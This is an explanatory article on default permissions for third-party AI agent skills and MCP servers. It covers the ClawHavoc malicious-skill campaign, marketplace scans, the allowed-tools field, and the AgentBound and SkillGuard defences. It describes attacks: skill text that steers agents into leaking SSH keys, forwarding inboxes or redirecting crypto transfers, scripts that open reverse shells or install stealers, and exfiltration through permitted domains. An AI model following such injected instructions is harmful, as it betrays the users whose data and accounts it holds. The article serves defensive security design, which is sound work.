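# Default permissions for third-party AI agent components, and when to grant more

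## External components and the authority they run with

An AI agent is a language model running inside an ordinary program, the host, which carries out the model's instructions, such as opening a file, running a command, fetching a web page or sending a message. To make the agent useful, people let the host act with their own access, so an agent on a laptop can usually reach the same files, logged-in accounts and saved keys as its user. People also extend their agents with skills, plugins, MCP servers and other components, most of them written by strangers. A permission profile is the set of resources and actions that a host lets a component use. Components have often run with no profile at all, so it is still unsettled what a profile should allow by default and what should justify a wider one.

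### Plugins, MCP servers and skills

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside developers in 2023 with plugins. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each plugin came with a typed list of the requests it would accept, the model filled in the parameters, and the code ran on the plugin maker's server. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and closed the scheme in April 2024. Developers now use "plugin" more broadly, for many kinds of add-on that a host can load.

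The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, followed in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through this shared protocol, so one server can work with many hosts. The model still calls typed operations with defined parameters. But the server may run on the user's machine with the user's access, and nobody has to review it before people install it.

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which has a short header with a name and a description, followed by instructions in plain prose. The folder may also hold scripts, but writing a skill takes no programming. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 88.5% of the 31,132 skills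 it examined contained only instructions.

### From download to first action

Li and colleagues give a sample skill for extracting text and tables from PDF files. To install it, the user only has to copy its folder from a marketplace to the place where the host looks for skills. When the host next starts, it reads the header of every installed skill and puts the names and descriptions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The model therefore receives text written by a third party before anyone has used the skill.

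Later the user asks for the tables in a report. The model compares the request with the skill descriptions, selects the PDF skill, and reads its full SKILL.md, which calls for running a bundled script, `extract.py`, on the report. The host runs the script as a program on the user's machine and returns its output to the model. In this sequence the model acts on the output without the script's source code ever entering its context.

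The skill has acted in two ways, and a host needs different controls for each. First, its text steered the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that an instruction to summarise the user's SSH keys (the credentials for logging in to other machines) and include them in the answer would disclose the keys without containing any suspicious code. Li and colleagues observe that skill instructions have the same authority as system-prompt content and that nothing marks them as untrusted. When these instructions conflict with the user's request, how the model responds depends on the model and the host.

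When a skill's script runs as a program, the model's judgement hardly matters. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a calculator skill whose Python file opened a reverse shell, which gives an attacker a command line on the user's machine. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill that offered to make GIF images. Its script downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent.

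Much of the earlier work on agent security helps little with either route. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing defences in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* and found that most guard against hostile text in emails, web pages and documents but assume that the tools themselves can be trusted.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is the access a component has merely because it runs inside the user's session. When a script such as `extract.py` tries to open a file, the operating system usually checks which account the process belongs to, but not who wrote the script or what the user wanted it to do.

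Installing a skill adds no new privilege, so an agent that could not open the payroll folder before the installation still cannot. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the skill gains standing to direct the agent, using whatever access the session already had. If the agent could already open the payroll folder, a third party can now influence what it does there, and keeps that influence in later sessions without asking again.

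*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988), the classic account of this kind of problem, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

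Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use. Agents fit this description closely but not perfectly, since an agent may hold only its user's authority while taking direction from both the user and the skill's author. In both cases, the deputy uses one party's access to do what another party wants. The script route is closer to what Hardy calls the companion problem, the Trojan horse, which is a program that people start willingly and that then abuses the access they lent it.

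In Hardy's account, checking file names did not work, because the compiler could not determine in advance which names were sensitive. Each clause added to permit a new kind of file access opened holes in secure programs, and each restriction broke legitimate ones. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen boolean operators. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies one file and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user with no ticket for the billing file could not have directed the output there. An agent host that worked this way would give `extract.py` access to the report and an output folder, but no general right to open files.

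### Least privilege, default-deny and sandboxing

Most later thinking about such limits builds on two principles from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access except under conditions its designers have stated. This is safer because somebody will overlook something in a large system. If the system denies access by default, the oversight blocks legitimate work and people complain, whereas an oversight in a system that allows access by default leaves a way in that may go unnoticed for years.

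Default-deny is the second principle applied to a permission profile, so the host refuses whatever the profile does not expressly allow. It is easily confused with least privilege and sandboxing, and product descriptions do little to distinguish them. Least privilege concerns how much the profile grants, which for the PDF skill might be reading one file and writing to one folder. Under default-deny, if the skill's script tries to contact a server that isn't in the profile, the host refuses. Sandboxing enforces that refusal by having the operating system or a container confine the process, even if the script was written to get around the restriction.

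A host can have default-deny permissions, least privilege or a sandbox without having the others. A default-deny profile that allows the whole home directory and all network traffic is far from least privilege. A sandbox that contains the user's credentials and has an open internet connection can confine a program and still let it send the credentials away. A carefully drawn profile that nothing enforces restricts only the components that comply voluntarily. A skill's authority also depends on where it runs. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md can run in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API and with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code has since added optional isolation modes.

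Sandboxing works better for a skill's scripts than for its text. A sandbox can confine a script to its own process and limit what it can access on the machine, but the text has no process of its own to confine. If the text leads the agent to send a private document through an email tool that the user has allowed, a sandbox around the script does not prevent it. The host has to control the tool call itself, which raises Hardy's difficulty again, since nothing in the call shows whether the user or the skill's author prompted it.

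Saltzer and Schroeder define confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. A skill that must read private files to do its job is a borrowed program and also needs confinement, which limits on file access alone cannot provide. The host must also limit egress, the traffic that leaves the user's machine or account.

### ClawHavoc

In early 2026 these possibilities became a practical problem for users of OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant with a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub. Publishing a skill there required a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. On 1 February the security company Koi (2026) reported that it had audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. It judged 341 of them malicious and traced 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi sells protection against such attacks,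 but it published the skills' names and enough detail about the attack for others to check its findings.

The malicious skills were disguised as tools that people wanted. Koi counted 111 posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 29 with names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, along with fake updaters and Google Workspace helpers. Their documentation looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section listed another piece of software as required. On Windows, this was a program that recorded keystrokes, hidden in a password-protected archive that antivirus scanners could not inspect. On a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal. The command downloaded a script, which downloaded a second script that installed Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer takes keychain passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions,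 SSH keys, files from the desktop and documents folders, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

These attacks needed only the files, shells and credentials within the agent's reach, not an operating system flaw or privilege escalation. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, makes the same observation about malicious skills generally. The clearest example in Koi's audit, and the crudest, is a skill called rankaj, which was presented as a weather tool but read OpenClaw's private settings file and sent the contents to an outside address. Two other skills offered working searches of a prediction market, but a line deep in their code opened a reverse shell whenever somebody searched. A weather tool needs neither the settings file nor that outside address, and a permission profile that allowed rankaj to reach only one weather service would have blocked both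 the file read and the upload.

Permission profiles can't be credited with stopping the whole campaign, though. By Koi's descriptions, 338 of the 341 skills depended on the agent or the user fetching and running a separate program. If the agent did it, the host's rules could have applied, but if the user pasted the command into a terminal, the malware ran outside the host and restrictions on the skill would not have affected it.

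Estimates of the campaign's size differ. Li and colleagues report that by 5 February the security firm Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which supplied 677. Koi had counted 824 by 16 February, when ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, includes 703 confirmed cases from 50 ClawHub accounts. Attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts, so some of the variation is probably due to how each source counts copies.

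### Early counts across other marketplaces

Researchers tried to measure the problem beyond ClawHub in two studies with the same lead author. They drew on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills from public code repositories.

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short files and dead links. They searched instructions and scripts for 14 risky patterns, ran a second set of automated scanners, and had a language model classify whatever either stage flagged. They found at least one pattern in 26.1% of the skills. When tested on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, the process caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, and 86.7% of its positive findings were correct.

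The one-in-four figure is widely cited, often without the study's definition of "vulnerability", which covers deliberate theft, careless code, and habits such as failing to fix the version of a software dependency. A smaller share of skills, 5.2%, had high-severity patterns, which the researchers treat as strong signs of malicious intent. But they set the severity of each pattern in advance, and nobody judged the intent behind each skill.

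Liu, Chen and colleagues applied a stricter test to 98,380 skills, which they gathered from the same two sites in January 2026. They used pattern matching, with help from a language model, to narrow these to 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect in an isolated container baited with fake keys and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. Of these, 762 set off at least one alarm. Two of the researchers reviewed all 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. A single actor, who used a template to impersonate known brands, was behind 54.1% of those 157.

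That is about 0.16% of the skills collected, roughly a thirtieth of the 5.2% in the earlier study. The figure is best read as a minimum, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they ran each container for at most sixty seconds, so an attacker could avoid detection by delaying the malicious behavior. *MalSkills* (2026), a later survey that used a different detector, reports a similarly low rate of roughly 0.3%, or 400 confirmed cases among about 150,000 skills from seven registries. Koi's first audit of ClawHub, by contrast, works out to 12%. A user's chance of encountering a malicious skill evidently varies a great deal by marketplace and month.

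Even at the higher rates, most skills are not known to be malicious, but they run with the same ambient authority. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from skillsmp.com and ClawHub in July and August 2026, mostly from the middle of the popularity range. Their automated assessment classified about one in twenty as threats. Seven in ten showed evidence of at least one consequential capability, such as running shell commands, writing files or using the network.

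## Declared, pre-approved and enforced permissions

If the header of the PDF skill lists the shell, the entry might be a declaration that the skill needs the shell, a pre-approval for the host to run the skill's shell commands without asking, or a restriction that makes the host block every tool the header leaves out. These three kinds of entry can look identical in the file.

| | If the author lists a tool | If the author leaves it out |
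|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Readers learn that the author expects the component to use it | Readers learn nothing, and the component can still use it |
| Pre-approval | The tool runs without a prompt | The host's ordinary rules apply, which often means a prompt |
| Restriction | The component may use it | The host refuses |

*Scan Before You Install* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in skills, recommends that security requirements distinguish the capabilities skill authors claim from the permissions the host enforces. The skill format shows how easily people can confuse the two.

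### The allowed-tools field

An author can list tools in an `allowed-tools` field in the header of SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, gives the example `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`. This covers shell commands that begin with git or jq (a program for handling structured data) and the tool that reads files.

Under the specification's full definition, this field lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". The field is experimental, and support may vary between hosts. Most people would take it for a complete list of what the skill may use, and the summary table makes that mistake easy by describing the contents as "pre-approved tools the skill may use". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and gave this field as an example.

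According to Anthropic's documentation, once the user or the model invokes a skill in Claude Code, the tools listed in the field run without a prompt until the user sends another message. Every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary permission settings. An agent following a skill that lists only git, jq and Read can therefore still write files, fetch web pages and run other shell commands, subject to the usual prompts. Deleting the field would restore the usual prompts for the listed tools but would not reduce what the skill can reach.

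Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad tool access this way and advises users to review the field in any skill that comes with a code repository. Claude Code applies the field in such skills even when running non-interactively in a folder the user has never marked as trusted.

The `allowed-tools` field can also approve the skill's own code. If the author adds an entry that matches the exact command for running a bundled script, such as `extract.py`, the script runs without a prompt. Skills in Claude Code may also contain commands that the host runs before the model reads the skill, inserting their output into the skill's text. These commands never produce a prompt. Outside auto mode, a command that would normally need approval stops the skill from loading unless `allowed-tools` covers it, so the same author can supply both the command and its approval. Claude Code does not run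 these commands on the user's machine for skills it downloads from the user's claude.ai account, and a setting disables them for most other skills.

Enforced restrictions on tools in Claude Code come mainly from the user or the user's organisation. Their deny rules block a tool, and other rules require Claude Code to ask the user before using one. Both kinds of rule override `allowed-tools`. An organisation can also tell Claude Code to ignore `allowed-tools` in personal and project skills. Skill authors can remove tools while the skill is active by using `disallowed-tools`, but this restriction ends when the user sends their next message, and a malicious author would leave it out.

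How much protection a pre-approval removes depends on who would have answered the prompt. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode, where Anthropic says a classifier decides most permission prompts instead of the user.

The skill format's closest equivalent to a declaration is `compatibility`, an optional free-text line. An author might write that the skill requires Docker and internet access. A person can use this information, but a host can't reliably check a sentence against what a script does. The standard format therefore offers a pre-approval and an informal declaration, and leaves it to the host to restrict what a skill can do.

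### What skill authors list

Pandey and colleagues compared the `allowed-tools` field with what skills can do. They studied 6,309 listings by 2,392 publishers, with 3,947 from skillsmp.com and 2,362 from ClawHub. One publisher accounts for 266 of the listings. The researchers sampled by popularity, using stars on skillsmp.com and downloads on ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and unused ones, which expose nobody. Their percentages therefore describe this sample, not either marketplace as a whole.

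A language model read every file in each skill and noted which capabilities it found evidence of. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in an isolated environment, and a model from a different company assessed the records of most of these runs. Unlike Liu, Chen and colleagues, the researchers did not select skills that looked suspicious, because they wanted to know what ordinary skills could reach.

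Half of the skills showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 35% that they could read files, 31% that they could write files, 31% that they could send network traffic, and 13% that they could access credentials. In 397 skills, credential access and network traffic occurred together, the combination needed to steal credentials. The sandbox runs recorded shell use in only about one skill in twelve, but a single session exercises few of a skill's capabilities.

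Threats were much rarer. The scanner gave 338 skills (5.4%) a threat verdict, rating 206 malicious and 132 suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which also have legitimate uses. The scanner separately rated how much damage each skill's access could do, and placed 1,621 skills in the top two bands. Four in five of those had no threat verdict, so a marketplace that screened only for threats would have let them through.

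Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header (12.7%) listed any tools in the permission field. The researchers compared these lists with the capabilities they had inferred, using the five classes that both could cover. They left out access to credentials and environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts, often including keys and passwords) because the format has no term for either.

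In 457 of the 770 lists, or 59%, the author left out something the skill could do. In 304, the author included something the skill showed no sign of needing. Both problems appeared in 157 lists, and only 166 had neither. The omissions were mostly shell commands and network traffic, while the unneeded entries were mostly file reading. ClawHub's authors used the field more often than skillsmp.com's, at 17.7% against 9.9%, but 88% of ClawHub's lists omitted something, compared with 31% of skillsmp.com's.

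By contrast, earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and voice-assistant skills found that developers requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Android prevents an app from using a permission it has not requested, so leaving out a necessary permission breaks the app, but a developer who requests too many may never notice. An agent skill can do the same things whatever permissions it lists, so its author has little reason to list them all.

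Calling these lists understated treats them as declarations, but the field pre-approves tools. An author who leaves out the shell may want the host to ask the user before each command, which is the more cautious choice. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that an omission leaves the prompts in place. The 304 lists with unneeded entries do loosen a session's permissions, because they remove prompts for tools that the skill has no apparent use for. The 59% figure is good evidence that reviewers can't tell from this field what a skill can do, but it does little to show that authors are hiding anything.

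The study also has a commercial interest behind it. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors, built and operates the scanner that produced every figure. The authors disclose this and add that no third party has evaluated the scanner. They have not released the scan reports, and the prompts and scoring rules are proprietary. To check the scanner, they read in full 140 randomly chosen skills with benign verdicts and found no missed threat. On 89 repeat scans, the verdict was the same 84% of the time. Both checks concern threat verdicts. The 59% depends on inferred capabilities, which come from a model's free-text labels, and the paper reports no comparable check of those. The low use of the field is much easier to confirm, since anyone can count the headers that contain it.

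Four proposals in the standard's repository would give authors better fields for declaring credentials, environment access, capabilities or required permissions. All four were still open in late August 2026. Even with these fields, a host would still have to turn the declaration into a restriction.

### AgentBound: limits around an MCP server

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest containing a short description and a list of capabilities. A capability here is a category of access, such as reading files, not an unforgeable ticket in Hardy's sense. The researchers defined a fixed set of fewer than twenty capabilities by starting from Android's permissions, dropping those that depend on phone hardware, and adding some that desktop programs need, such as access to environment variables and the clipboard.

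In AgentBound's running example, an agent writes documentation for a codebase using two servers, one for files and one for web pages. The file server's manifest lists permission to read and write files, and the web server's lists outgoing network access. These entries are too general to enforce, so the host asks the user to make them specific. The user might let the file server read the code folder and write to the README file, and let the web server connect to one documentation site. If the agent requests something that a server's manifest doesn't list, such as access to an environment variable for the file server, AgentBound aborts the run.

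AgentBound then starts each server in its own container with no initial privileges. It attaches the user-approved folders, as read-only where appropriate, and passes in only the approved environment variables. Inside the container, it installs the server's package from a public registry, looks up the network addresses of the approved sites, and sets a firewall to allow traffic only to those addresses. The server's code needs no changes. If a hostile instruction later causes the model to try to overwrite the source code or send it to an unapproved website, the attempt fails.

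AgentBound installs the package before it applies the firewall rules. Packages from npm, one of the two registries it uses, can run their own code during installation. The container would confine that code, but the firewall would not yet block its network traffic.

Once the rules are in place, enforcement does not depend on anyone recognising an attack. Bühler and colleagues tested a tampered Google Maps server whose code assembles a non-Google address from character codes, so that someone skimming the source sees only Google's address. The container blocked the connection because the profile allowed connections only to Google's address. They also wrote a server that tries to steal an SSH key. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere. With file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

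In a test on fourteen malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight of the attacks, by the testers' account, and a ninth depending on the route the attacker took. The other five either stayed within the server's permissions or did not touch the machine's resources.

Enforcing the permissions adds little delay. Operations such as reading a file or fetching a page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and about 0.3 milliseconds longer on Linux. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, which is short compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

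Writing the manifests is harder. Existing servers don't have them, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to produce manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. One model read each server's code and documentation and drafted five versions of its manifest, and another model merged them. 83.1% of the finished manifests included permission for outgoing network access, 79.6% for reading environment variables and 74.1% for reading files. Most popular servers would therefore need some permission granted before they could work under a profile that denied all three.

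The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers as public GitHub issues. Based on the paper's percentages, 71 developers never replied, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline figure, that 80.9% of generated manifests are correct, is therefore based on 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts. The 95% confidence interval for such a small sample runs from about 60% to 92%, and it doesn't account for any difference between developers who answered and those who did not. One developer objected that the server only called web services and had no need to read files. Another wanted access to environment variables limited to those the server uses.

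No developer pointed out a missing capability, but two of the researchers found omissions when they compared the generated manifests with ones they wrote by hand for 48 of the same 96 servers. The two manifests were identical for 28 servers. The other 20 had 29 differences in total, and in 23 of these the model had left out something that the person had included. The paper reports this as accuracy of about 96%, which includes agreement about every capability that a server does not need. Operators may find it more useful to know that about two in five generated manifests differed from the handwritten version.

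Other evidence suggests that models err in both directions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites AuthBench, a benchmark on which coding agents frequently left out necessary permissions and added unnecessary ones. Bühler and colleagues intend the generated manifest as a first draft for the developer to review.

### SkillGuard: checks on tool calls

A container cannot confine a skill's text, so Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, check the agent's tool calls instead.

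Pan and colleagues distinguish a context plane from an action plane. On the context plane, a skill supplies instructions, examples, documents or memories that change how the model reasons. On the action plane, it leads the agent to open files, run code, use secrets, send network traffic or pass work to other agents. They argue that hosts need controls on each plane. A rule about actions may block one harmful call but leave the hostile text in place to influence later decisions. A defence that marks text as untrusted does not limit what the agent does after accepting that text.

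Each entry in a SkillGuard manifest names a capability and specifies whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also set limits, such as keeping file access within the project folder. SkillGuard loads the workspace's default permissions when a session starts. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the entries from that skill's manifest.

From then on, the host runs SkillGuard before every tool call. SkillGuard maps the host's name for the tool to one of its own capabilities and looks for an entry for that capability whose limits allow the call. If it finds one, the call goes ahead unless the entry requires the user's approval. If it finds none, SkillGuard asks the user or blocks the call. A user can approve an action once or for the whole session, and a session-wide approval keeps the limits of the original entry.

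Shell commands take more work to check because a single command can read files, install software and contact a server. Before one runs, a helper agent reads the command and any script it refers to, and lists the permissions they would need. SkillGuard then checks that list against the manifest, and blocks the command if the helper's analysis fails. In the paper's example, an attacker has added a step to a Word-document skill that tells the agent to run `file_backup.py`. The helper finds that the script would post the document to an outside server. The manifest doesn't include posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

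This protection depends on the helper correctly predicting what a script will do. Once the script starts, SkillGuard does not monitor its individual operations, so a script with well-disguised network code could get through. AgentBound's firewall would block the connection however the script was written. But SkillGuard can stop a tool call that a skill's text prompted, even when the skill has no script.

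SkillGuard covers the context plane less thoroughly than its design suggests. Its manifest can restrict the loading of outside content, but SkillGuard checks permissions at tool calls, and a model can follow instructions already in its context without making one. The researchers' survey of 1,260 marketplace skills provides little evidence about this coverage. They marked every explicit instruction to act on a resource and found 1,408 such resources in 784 skills. Their vocabulary covered all but one of these resources, but only two of the 1,408 concerned context.

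Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs clean skills with tampered versions. For each skill, one tampered version had a malicious instruction that blended in with the legitimate steps, and another had an obvious malicious instruction. Three coding agents, each using a relatively small model, ran the skills. Another model judged whether the attack succeeded and whether the user's task did. The table gives both success rates, first without SkillGuard and then with it. The task rates come from the runs with blended attacks.

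| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78.0% → 54.0% | 56.0% → 36.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI | 24.0% → 6.0% | 48.0% → 14.0% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code | 4.0% → 2.0% | 6.0% → 4.0% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard prevented about half of the successful attacks, and somewhat fewer of the blended ones. Successful attacks fell most sharply on Codex CLI, which was also the only agent to complete fewer tasks (32 of 41, down from 40). Pan and colleagues suggest that SkillGuard blocked legitimate steps whose permissions were missing from the manifest, a problem to expect when manifests are incomplete under default-deny. Claude Code's low attack rates make it look safer than it is, because it sometimes failed to finish complicated tasks,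 including the attacker's.

The checks also increased the use of tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for, by 24.7% on average. Codex CLI's average run time rose from 190 to 365 seconds, partly because it made new plans after each refusal. Claude Code's fell from 338 to 193 seconds because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked something.

During the test, the researchers approved every permission that a manifest declared. They describe the results as a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness, because a real user might refuse a suspicious request. That is reasonable only if the manifests are honest. Two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean skills, so each attack had to succeed with permissions that an honest author would have requested. A malicious publisher would write the manifest too, and could declare that the Word skill needs to post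 to the web. SkillGuard would then have allowed the upload under this test's rules. The results apply best to a trustworthy skill that someone altered after its manifest was written, and are much weaker evidence about a skill that was malicious from the start.

### Harmful use of granted permissions

About a fifth of the attacks succeeded even with honest manifests. Pan and colleagues found that these attacks typically used permissions the skill already had. One altered email skill included an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding requires the same permissions as sending, which the skill needed to do its job. Another attack had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document, which requires only permission to read and write files.

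Pan and colleagues propose tighter entries that name the domains a skill may contact. These would stop a skill from uploading files to an attacker's server, but not from forwarding the user's mail to the attacker, because the user's own messages and the attacker's copies go through the same email service domain. To prevent the forwarding, the host would also have to check the recipient.

Two of the five attacks that AgentBound failed to stop used connections that were permitted. In one, the description of a time server contains an instruction for the agent to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to an address chosen by the attacker. The time server never exceeds its own permissions, because a separate wallet tool makes the transfer over a connection it is allowed to use. In the other, a WeChat server has a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into its database queries. The server can't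 work without its database, so the container has to allow that connection.

*Scan Before You Install* demonstrates the problem with an agent that had two seemingly harmless permissions, to read its own conversation history and to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had earlier retrieved a GitHub issue containing a hidden instruction to send information to a recipient the attacker had named. This instruction returned to the model's context through the stored history. Permission to send Slack messages did not mean that the user had agreed to send that information to that person. The paper recommends that security requirements for skills specify how the user's authorisation applies when data moves from one tool to another.

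A host can tie a grant to a particular object, as Hardy's tickets did. The user might approve one recipient for an email, or one address and amount for a transfer, and the host would then refuse a request in which an attacker had changed those details. The altered document is harder to block, because the user gave the agent that file to edit and the agent edited nothing else. To detect the change, someone has to compare the new text with what the user asked for.

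## What a default profile should allow and deny

A default profile applies before anyone has examined a component, so it has to let honest skills work and still limit malicious ones. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a useful starting point in January 2026. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sorts an agent's actions into four tiers:

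1. The organisation blocks critical files outside the workspace (the folder the agent is working in), and users can't override the block.
2. The agent reads and writes freely inside the workspace, except for configuration files.
3. A short list permits particular operations that some function needs, such as reading one named SSH key.
4. The host refuses everything else unless the user approves the individual case.

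NVIDIA designed these tiers for a whole agent. A stranger's component should start with less access, because its job is narrower and the user knows nothing about its author.

Once a month, a hypothetical skill called expense-upload reads the user's expense reports, reformats them with a bundled script, `upload.py`, and uploads them to the company's accounting service. It logs in with an API token, a string that identifies the user to the service much as a password would. The job involves one folder, one token and one internet domain. Without a profile, the skill could access everything on the laptop that the user can open.

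### Defaults for each type of access

The table gives a defensible default for a component nobody has examined, what that default breaks, and the narrowest exception that would restore some useful function.

| Access | Default | What stops working | Narrowest useful exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read files the user selects; write to an empty output folder | Skills that search a whole project or edit files in place | One more folder, read-only where possible |
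| Network | No connections | Web search, online services, most MCP servers | One named domain, limited to certain operations if the host can check them |
| Secrets | None in files, environment variables or the model's context | Anything that logs in to a service | One token that the host adds to requests for one service |
| Running programs | None | Skills with scripts, software builds and tests | The component's own scripts, in a sandbox with the profile's limits |
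| Installing packages | None | Scripts that need extra libraries | Fixed versions of named packages from an approved registry |
| Persistence | No scheduled jobs, startup entries or edits to shell profiles | Reminders, monitoring, nightly syncing | One job that the user creates through the host |
| Host settings | No changes, even with approval | Skills that configure the agent or install other skills | None for the component; the user can make the change directly |
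| Other components | No calls | Skills that combine several tools | One named action of one tool |
| Context | Text loads only when the user invokes the component | Automatic selection of skills by the model | Automatic selection of a skill whose text the user has read |

Limits on writing files matter because some files act as programs. A terminal runs `~/.zshrc`, a shell profile, each time it opens, so a component that can edit that file can run any command later, outside its sandbox. NVIDIA also describes how an attacker could change addresses in `~/.gitconfig` to redirect data, or put a doctored copy of Python where the system will find it. NVIDIA makes limits on writing outside the workspace mandatory but only recommends limits on reading. Both should be mandatory for an unknown component, because otherwise a single network exception would let it send out anything it can read.

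Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, separates actions that the host can undo from those it can't. A file write is reversible only if the host holds the change in a buffer and can restore the earlier version. A separate output folder gives much the same protection more simply, because the originals stay untouched. Expense-upload can put its reformatted reports there, but a skill that edits files in place can't work this way. Users will probably notice this default more than any other, since 365 of the 1,408 resources that Pan and colleagues found in skill instructions were files and another 245 were source code.

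Websites and online services accounted for 225 more, and Bühler and colleagues found that most popular MCP servers need outgoing network access too. Exceptions will therefore be common, but someone will have to name the domain. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks on working agents. When an agent could not open arbitrary outside connections, the testers had to work entirely by manipulating it in conversation, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

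Permission to reach a named domain can still be too broad. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, warns that allowing github.com can create a way to send data out. Anyone, including an attacker, can open an account there. The host also has to control DNS lookups, which turn domain names into network addresses, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

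NVIDIA's testers found secrets in environment variables, code repositories and command histories. Egress limits did not fully protect these secrets, because the testers could get an agent to reveal them in the chat through several harmless-looking requests. A component is safest when it never holds the secret. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a sandbox that contains only a placeholder. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, runs outside the sandbox and writes the real credential into each matching request. Docker also lets users restrict a secret to particular domains, and LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* works in a similar way. Expense-upload could use its token through such a proxy without being able to read it.

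Denying access to secrets would affect few skills, since Pan and colleagues counted only 45 secrets among the 1,408 resources. It would affect MCP servers much more, because they commonly read their keys from environment variables.

Denying persistence removes very little functionality. A scheduled job or an edited shell profile takes effect after the session ends, when the host may no longer be checking anything. Pan and colleagues counted nine scheduled jobs across 1,260 skills, so at most nine skills included an explicit request for one.

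The host's own settings need the strictest rule. They may contain the list of allowed commands, the standing instructions for every session, and hooks, which are commands that the host runs automatically at set moments. Hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA concludes that an agent should be unable to change the settings files even if the user approves, so the user has to edit them directly. Metere is more permissive about skills, and would let an agent modify a loaded one if a person approves and the host logs the change. For an unknown component, NVIDIA's rule is safer, since one mistaken approval could let the agent remove every other limit. However, a skill could still trick the user into pasting a harmful line into a settings file, as the ClawHavoc skills tricked people into pasting commands into a terminal.

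A skill can gain access that its own profile denies by calling another component. For example, if expense-upload has no network access but can call a browser tool, it can send out the user's data by having the browser open a URL that contains it. The host should allow a call only if both components' profiles allow the resulting action. Any exception should name both the tool and the action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) observes that searching tickets, changing records and sending messages carry different risks, even when one familiar service offers all three.

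Text is the hardest of these to restrict. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, explains that a text-only skill runs in the model's context window, where the only boundary is which instructions the model follows. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, often gets past that boundary. Requiring users to invoke an unknown skill by name at least keeps its description out of their other sessions. This requirement is the most debatable default in the table, because automatic selection is much of the format's appeal.

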